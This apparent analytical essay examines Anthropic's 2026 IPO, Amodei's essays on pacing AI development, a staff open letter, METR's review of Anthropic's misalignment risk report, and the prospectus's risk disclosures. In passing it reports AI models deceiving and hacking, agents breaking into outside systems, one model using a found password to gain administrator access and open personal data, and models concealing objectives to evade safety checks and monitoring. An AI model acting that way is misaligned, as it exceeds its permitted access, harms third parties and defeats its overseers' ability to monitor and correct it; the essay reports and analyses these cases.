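Some people suspected that Anthropic had staged the exchange to promote its shares. State of AI replied that no bank selling shares wants a headline in which the company's alignment lead says there is no plan. That seems right, since anyone at Anthropic who was mainly worried about the IPO would have preferred Hubinger and Marks to keep quiet. Evidently the two felt able to speak.

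### The staff letter

Coxon and Hubinger had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier developers published in late July. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no means of pacing the whole field. According to Fortune (2026), one of their main concerns was recursive self-improvement combined with misalignment, in which an AI has goals that its developers didn't intend.

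Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

More than 1,300 people had signed by September. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its head of safety Saachi Jain, Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noticed that SpaceX's AI staff were conspicuously missing. He also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on 28 July with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

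| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google's staff were the least willing to sign, though they should have been the most willing if dependence on outside money made employees afraid to support pacing. The comparison is rough, because LinkedIn figures are unreliable and Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI. Signing was also easier at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Still, 267 of the 1,134 people on the list that day signed anonymously, according to a copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They may have feared their managers or just wanted to avoid attention.

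The companies gave up little by endorsing the letter, because the signatories asked nothing of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the race, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He thought "emerging risks" was vague enough for the public to think of hacking incidents when the signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and wise, because it let more people sign.

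Some signatories were more candid in the comments they attached. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," and added that these dynamics make catastrophe much more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI pressures developers to cut corners on safety. Scholz stated the central claim of a self-critical analysis of the AI race but gave no analysis to support it. Dependence on funding rounds can't explain why Google has published no such analysis.

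### Amodei's September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

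He also explained why he had changed his mind. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought developers would have nothing useful to do with the extra time, because studying that period's models to learn about dangerous agents was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

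His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside safety assessors ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in the same way.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
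- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Embedded evaluators are the only measure Anthropic committed to unilaterally. They make other promises easier to check but don't slow the company down. They could be very useful for studying the race, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see whether the company had cut safety tests short to meet a launch deadline. The public would learn of this only if the evaluator could publish, so it matters that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly wanted control over evaluators' publications.

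Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Like the earlier calls for a joint pause, this proposal would suit a developer worried about its investors as well as one that cared only about safety.

### The November sequel

In the sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that American legislation on frontier AI should have at least five elements:

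- requirements for developers to assess the risks of their models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Amodei wanted a federal law to be mostly a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. But a month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. Amodei's essay was stricter than this draft, which the company had been working on in private. Amodei may have listened to the criticism, or the draft may have been an opening bid in a negotiation.

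Amodei also said that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had paused some model launches. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable.

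| Measure | Who would act | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, alone | None directly |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Anthropic, alone and once | Delays its next model |
| 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research | Anthropic, alone, as an experiment | Very small |
| Longer waiting period | Developers covered by a new law | Larger |
| Common limits on progress | Developers in democracies, with government support | Potentially large |
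| International agreement | Governments | Potentially large |

The six-week delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will bear a cost without waiting for its rivals. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the 12% discount rate used earlier, postponing all of Anthropic's expected income by six weeks would reduce the company's value by about 1.3%, or $12.5 billion at May's $965 billion valuation. The real cost could be much lower because Anthropic still sells its existing models, or higher if customers leave for a better one. Shareholders also benefited, because securing the weights protects the company's most valuable property.

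Amodei revealed the delay after the IPO, when it could no longer affect the price that the first public investors paid. Fear of their reaction might explain that timing, but it would have been misplaced, because the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters).

The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Under its promise, Anthropic can still sell the new model during the wait, and its researchers can keep using the old one. If they work 80% as fast with the old model (an invented figure), they do 11.2 days' worth of work in 14 days, so the wait delays them by 2.8 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 18 days. The delay will be shorter than the wait as long as the old model is of any use.

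### The "race to the top"

Amodei's case for Anthropic's existence is the "race to the top", and in the sequel he set it out more fully. It runs roughly like this:

1. The danger from AI isn't fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train, test and protect their models.
2. Anthropic builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods and its analyses of risk.
3. Because its good practices attract staff and customers, competitors copy them.
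4. Safety therefore improves across the industry, and it improves more if Anthropic is in the lead, because a leader has more influence.
5. This improvement outweighs any harm that Anthropic does by speeding up the field.

If all of this is true, the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. Amodei supported most of these claims by reasoning, and offered direct evidence mainly for the claim that competitors copy Anthropic's responsible practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of one of these practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them.

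This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. He gave no numbers and named no specific practice. Even if a company becomes interested in a practice, it may not adopt it, and adopting it may not make its models much safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may cite whatever they think Anthropic likes to hear, which would give its rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

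Outsiders can check Amodei's account against the dates of written safety frameworks, in which developers set out what they will do if their models reach dangerous abilities. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order fits his account, but the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so officials may deserve as much of the credit. A competitor that follows Anthropic's example could also follow its decision in February 2026 to drop a safety promise.

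*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical essay on the forum LessWrong, lists as a point in Anthropic's favour that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Amodei wrote that there is "a real tension" in the strategy, because leading gives Anthropic more influence but "being ahead also accelerates the field". That last clause is his only mention of the harm, and it is the plainest statement by any of these companies' chief executives that his own company's success speeds up AI development. He didn't estimate how much sooner rivals had released a model because of Claude. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to navigate the tension for six years, had made many mistakes, and had a track record that in his view "validates the overall strategy".

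Judging whether the strategy works requires at least a rough estimate of how much copying lowers risk and how much acceleration raises it. Suppose that the practices competitors copy from Anthropic cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20%. If acceleration then raises the remaining risk by 25%, the benefit is gone, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If acceleration raises it by only 10%, Anthropic would have made the world safer, and if by 40%, more dangerous. Someone could agree with everything Amodei wrote about copying and still believe any of these three figures for acceleration.

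Acceleration is hard to measure, but Anthropic could start. Amodei evidently has some way of learning how competitors respond to Anthropic's recruiting, and the same contacts might know whether those competitors hurried a launch after a new Claude came out. Anthropic could also ask forecasters what would happen if it released a model later, a question OpenAI put to forecasters about GPT-4 in 2023, and publish the answers. Investors might dislike the results. Amodei might too, whoever owned the shares, because he has spent six years on the strategy.

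### What the critics dispute

Mowshowitz reads the sequel as an admission that Anthropic "is racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", and so draws others into both races. That goes somewhat further than Amodei, who explicitly denied that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Coxon described Anthropic's staff as racing for almost exactly that reason. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it plans something similar, which is to reach the most capable AI it can control as fast as possible and then use its lead to pause for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

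The dispute is partly about whether Anthropic has to lead. In a footnote, Amodei accepted that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason for Anthropic to stay second. If most of its influence comes from being a respectable competitor, the extra influence from being first may not be worth the extra acceleration. If rivals ignore everyone but the leader, Amodei's position is stronger. The dispute is also about how safe the practices at "the top" are. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate. If he is right, spreading them does little good.

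Other critics thought the proposed slowdown was far too small. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement close to essential, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help get one. Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first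 and because he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to any self-regulation by the industry. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing an IPO and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader has a particular interest in slowing everyone down, because a general limit on speed makes it harder for rivals to overtake it. The leader also loses the most if it slows down alone, which may be why Anthropic's unilateral commitments are so much smaller than its joint ones.

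In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) answered the stronger charge that companies invent the danger to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. He pointed out that many AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. These facts are good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but they don't settle whether money affects which remedies a company proposes or how closely it examines its own part in the problem.

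### Antitrust law and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The obstacle is antitrust law, which can apply even when competitors coordinate for safety. Employees including Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google had raised the same obstacle in July.

On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for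 one.

The subscribers may well lose. American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and executives who praise the same idea in public haven't necessarily made one. Even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from talking about a joint slowdown, whether or not the company has investors. A waiver might have reassured the lawyers, but most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. They were more favourable to guidance from regulators.

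Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, although Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60. Competition is a better explanation for this gap than antitrust law, which prevents Anthropic from simply arranging a common speed limit with OpenAI but lets a company slow its own research for as long as it likes.

### METR's review of the risk report

Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's account of its own risk, because the nonprofit METR has reviewed one part of it. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR published its assessment on 20 October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

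METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That protection disappears as models improve, and Anthropic's business is to improve them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR's review therefore supports Hubinger's assurance about current models, for now, more than it supports the methods behind it.

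METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing gaps in its monitoring could help someone exploit them. The company was probably not determined to hide bad news from investors, because it let METR see the examples and publish its criticism about a month before the IPO.

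The review covered Anthropic's models, and there is no comparable report on the company's effect on competitors. Amodei named METR as an example of an organisation that could supply embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could examine more than the models, but they would depend on Anthropic for continued access, which might make them slower to criticise it.

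## Anthropic's prospectus and how investors responded

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, six days after METR published its review, and sold its shares about three weeks later. Amodei wrote his essays for the general public, but Anthropic wrote the prospectus for prospective investors and could face heavy legal penalties for leaving things out. Its share price gives at least some indication of how much the warnings in the prospectus cost the company.

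### How a prospectus differs from an essay

Amodei can choose what to leave out of an essay, but a company selling shares to the American public has to describe the material risks of buying them. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would be likely to consider it important. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a prospectus that misled them or omitted a material fact it should have included, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

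Damages depend on how far the shares fall below their offering price. If Anthropic's shares dropped from $83 to $50, and the company couldn't show that something else had caused the fall, buyers could recover up to $33 on each of 980 million shares, or about $32 billion. The directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable.

Lawyers have a strong reason to include every plausible danger, even ones the company would never mention in a launch post, because a missing warning could cost billions while an unnecessary one does little harm. A long list of warnings is therefore weak evidence that managers take any one of them seriously.

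The duty to disclose covers only risks to investors. Suppose Anthropic knew that its launches led rivals to cut their safety testing. The public would bear most of the extra danger, and Anthropic would have to disclose it only if it was also likely to harm shareholders. Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the company, even if its own models weren't to blame (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), so a launch that made rivals careless could harm its shareholders too. But the law gives a company little reason to study its effect on rivals, and a company that has never done so has no finding to disclose.

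### What Anthropic told investors

According to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 words for Meta's and 50,400 for that of the quantum computing company Quantinuum. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 pages and SpaceX's takes up 38. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as losing key staff. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counted nine risk factors about safety, six of which concern AI itself.

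*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. The company wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

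The warning about safety research is more specific. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". METR had raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's methods the week before.

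Some of the disclosures concern events that had already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while their hacking abilities were being tested. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company had a legal reason to disclose the incidents, because American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as only possible when it has already occurred.

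On 2 November Anthropic amended its prospectus to add that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The definition comes from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. An investor could read the passage as a warning about new costs or as a promise of faster progress.

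### Anthropic's own pace

Anthropic came closest to criticising its own pace in a passage about competition, where it told investors that its speed could make its models more dangerous. It wrote that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

In the passages that reporters and analysts quoted, Anthropic doesn't say that its launches push OpenAI or Google to move faster, or that its spending brings dangerous AI closer. Reporters could have missed such a statement in a filing of about 240,000 words, but they were looking for striking admissions like these.

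Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop", and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, apart from the embedded evaluators. The table compares the prospectus with Amodei's two essays.

| Subject | Prospectus | Amodei's essays |
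|---|---|---|
| Worst case | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| Recursive self-improvement | The core business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading | The law should set a speed limit to prevent the full version |
| Pacing | Only across the industry, in Mowshowitz's reading | Mostly joint, plus a six-week delay and a 14-day wait that Anthropic chose alone |
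| Effect on rivals | Nothing in the quoted passages | "Being ahead also accelerates the field" |

The two positions on recursive self-improvement conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei wants the law to prevent only the full version, and Anthropic could earn a great deal from AI that does most of the research under supervision. In June, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If Mowshowitz is right, by October it was telling investors that its business depended on achieving it.

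The difference over rivals is harder to explain away. Amodei published his sentence about accelerating the field on 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading. The point is short and fairly obvious, and it carried little legal risk in an essay. In a prospectus, lawyers would have had to consider whether regulators or plaintiffs could use it against the company.

Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic warned investors its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". The chatbot subscribers who sued in September had already based their case on what the companies' leaders said in public. Anthropic thus confirmed in writing that the risk of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful about self-criticism. Shareholders would bear part of the cost of losing a lawsuit, but a company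 with no outside investors would worry about lawsuits too.

### Two criticisms of the text

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He suspects that the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He also accuses the company of understating how much it would pay for safety.

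The warning made headlines around the world, so Anthropic can hardly have hidden it, but Mowshowitz has a good point that it is weakly worded. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but none of the quoted passages gives a probability. AI "could pose" an existential risk whether the chance is one in four or one in a million, and an investor who read only the prospectus would probably guess a far lower figure than Amodei's.

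Later events support his complaint about the cost of safety. After the listing, Amodei revealed a six-week training delay, which goes beyond what Mowshowitz found in the October text. Anthropic may have decided on the delay after writing that text, or it may have wanted to sound less willing to slow down while it was selling shares. The second explanation would mean that investors' expectations softened what Anthropic published. But the timing alone doesn't show this, and a lawyer might also have advised against promising sacrifices that the company could fail to make.

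Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, raises a different objection, that the prospectus covers the losses AI could cause Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He and Oxfam compiled a register of 103 risks from AI. When he compared it with the filing, he found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling.

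Anthropic's prospectus does discuss some harm to the public. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that would "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". Chakravorti would reply that the prospectus mentions such harm only because it might become a cost to Anthropic. He is right, but his complaint is mainly about the legal form of a prospectus, and any company's would have the same fault.

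Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti's proposed remedy is a separate "Public Risk Statement" covering harm to third parties. An estimate of whether a developer's launches speed up its rivals would belong in such a statement, even if the estimate had no bearing on the share price.

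### Revenue and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast when it sold its shares, although the growth had begun to slow.

| Period (2026) | Revenue | Change on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +144% | Profit of $974 million |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | +47% | Loss of $567 million |

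The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of accounting charges for matching employees' donations. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by its rising valuation, as The Register explains in a passage quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

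Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. It could have paid its bills for some time without an IPO, so it was under less immediate pressure to please investors than a company about to run out of cash.

Anthropic's longer-term obligations are much larger. By 2 November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the next two decades, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google's cloud business accounts for $121 billion of that total, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier. The October filing also included contracts of $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft.

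Some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand for Claude, and missing a payment could put Anthropic in default on other contracts. Customers, however, can cut their spending quickly, because 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from charges based on use, according to Huxiu.

These commitments make any slowdown more expensive. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion and the 12% discount rate used earlier, a one-year delay in all of Anthropic's expected income would cost its shareholders about $161 billion if its bills were delayed by a year too. If it instead had to pay the $895 billion on time, in equal amounts over 20 years, those payments would be worth about $334 billion today, and the delay would cost shareholders about $197 billion. This is a rough illustration, and the cost would be higher if more of the bills fall due early, which seems likely.

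Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it needs to release models continuously and that the returns on safety spending are unclear, according to a machine-written summary of The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). A developer with fixed bills and customers who can leave would need new models whether or not its shares were publicly traded.

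### Political retaliation

The prospectus also contains good evidence of pressure from the American government rather than investors. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which marks it as a danger to national security.

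Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or stop buying. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks, and Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

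This government pressure is better documented than any of the alleged pressure from investors. The government is named, the order is public, and a court ruling called the government's actions retaliatory, although the appeal weakens that ruling somewhat. An executive at any American developer could reasonably conclude that a company can lose government business by taking a public position on safety.

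The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about research on the AI race. A finding that American companies should slow down might annoy the government more, since officials see AI as a contest with China, or less, since it wouldn't limit what the Pentagon could use. Anthropic also kept speaking out, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing about seven months after Trump's announcement, while the case was still in court.

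Political and financial pressure are hard to separate. If customers leave because of a government order, revenue falls and shareholders lose money. An executive who kept quiet out of fear of the Pentagon would also be protecting the share price, and only one of those reasons might appear in the documents.

### The founders' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders designed the company so that public shareholders can't take control of it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of share:

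- **Class A** shares are the ones the public can buy. Each has one vote.
- **Class F** is a single share held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, however many other shares exist, and no right to any profits.
- **Class T** shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. These shares let the trust elect and remove a majority of the board.
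- **Class E** shares give employees a vote on certain limited matters.
- **Class N** shares, held mainly by business partners, have no votes except where the law requires them.

Anthropic's founders can outvote all other shareholders combined, and the trust chooses most of the directors. An activist investor who wanted the company to stop publishing alarming research could complain or sell, but could not replace the board. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives the directors some legal protection when they weigh safety against profit. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, so a member of the public who thinks Anthropic is racing too fast cannot sue on those grounds.

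These protections are stronger than those OpenAI's board had in 2023, when pressure from staff and investors brought Altman back. Anthropic's founders both run the company and hold the votes, so shareholders would find it much harder to force a change on them.

The trust would be a weaker check on the founders themselves. Mowshowitz reads the terms as letting the founders overrule it if the employees agree, though he expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If the trust's directors wanted to slow down against the founders' wishes, they could end up much like OpenAI's board.

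If Anthropic publishes nothing about its effect on the race, shareholders' votes are a poor explanation, but informal pressure could still matter. A lower share price makes it harder to recruit people who are paid partly in shares and more expensive to raise money for computing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have influence that doesn't depend on voting, because Anthropic can't easily train a model without their cloud contracts, which come to about $276 billion.

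### The share sale as a test

Anthropic sold its shares after telling investors that its technology might destroy humanity, so the sale looks like a test of whether such warnings reduce what investors will pay. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, listed a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offering to 980 million shares. Its own proceeds, before fees, were about $79 billion, up from the planned $56 billion to $63 billion.

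Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at that price, counting all the shares that employees and others may receive later. The other values in the table scale that figure with the share price.

| Stage | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Planned range | $70 to $78 | $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion |
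| Final offer price, 18 November | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| End of the first day | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |

Anthropic's shares finished their first day 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The opening price valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026), but the price dropped to about $97 within half an hour.

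The sale does show that a developer can tell investors its product may cause a catastrophe, admit that its safety measures may not keep up, and still hold the largest IPO in history. An executive who wanted to suppress a similar warning because it would frighten investors away would now have a much weaker case.

It is impossible to tell from the sale whether the warnings lowered the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without them. Newspapers had reported the main warning in September, and Anthropic left the planned price range blank on 2 November, filling it in only after the warnings were public. The banks had therefore already allowed for any effect on demand when they suggested $70 to $78, and the final price of $83 shows only that demand was higher than they expected. The 17% gain on the first day is also measured from a price set after the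 warnings were public, and it is roughly the average for an American IPO over the past few decades.

Growth could explain the high price even if the warnings did nothing to raise it. The company's value rose by about 55% between the May funding round and the IPO, and part of that rise was the new cash. Revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters alone. The $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with the 35 times that OpenAI's investors paid in March. When news of the slower third quarter came out, prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. These markets can be small and unreliable, but their reaction suggests that traders were watching growth closely.

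Scarcity probably helped too. The offering was only about 5% of the company, and investors who wanted shares in a business devoted entirely to frontier AI had few alternatives because OpenAI had postponed its own IPO. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Many of them may never have opened the prospectus, since the section on risks alone takes more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

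Investors may also have doubted that anyone would slow down. If they believed Anthropic would slow down only by agreement with its rivals, and thought such an agreement unlikely, they had little reason to lower their valuation of the company to account for a slowdown. Amodei's promotional video for the IPO would have encouraged them, since he spoke of "an age of miracles", although he also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully.

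The warning about humanity is a particularly poor test because investors can't avoid the danger by buying something else. If AI kills everyone, supermarket shares and government bonds become worthless too, so a rational investor who believes the warning has no financial reason to prefer them. Investors should care much more about losses that fall on Anthropic alone, such as those from a long unilateral pause or from evidence that makes it liable for a rival's accident. A self-critical study of Anthropic's launches would contain information relevant to such losses, and the IPO provides little evidence of how investors would react to it.

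### The response to Amodei's second essay

Amodei's second essay was a somewhat better test, because it included a new sacrifice that Anthropic had made alone. By the earlier calculation, the six-week delay would justify a fall of about $20 billion at the IPO valuation. Instead, the shares rose 8% in early trading on the day he published the essay, adding about $120 billion to the company's value.

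The 8% rise isn't unusual enough to credit to the essay, because the share price was very unstable. Less than two weeks earlier, on their first day of trading, the shares lost about 13% in half an hour. Other news may also have moved the shares that morning, and the essay can explain the rise only if investors had read it by then. If they had, some may have liked the tighter security and the prospect of a law that would slow rivals too.
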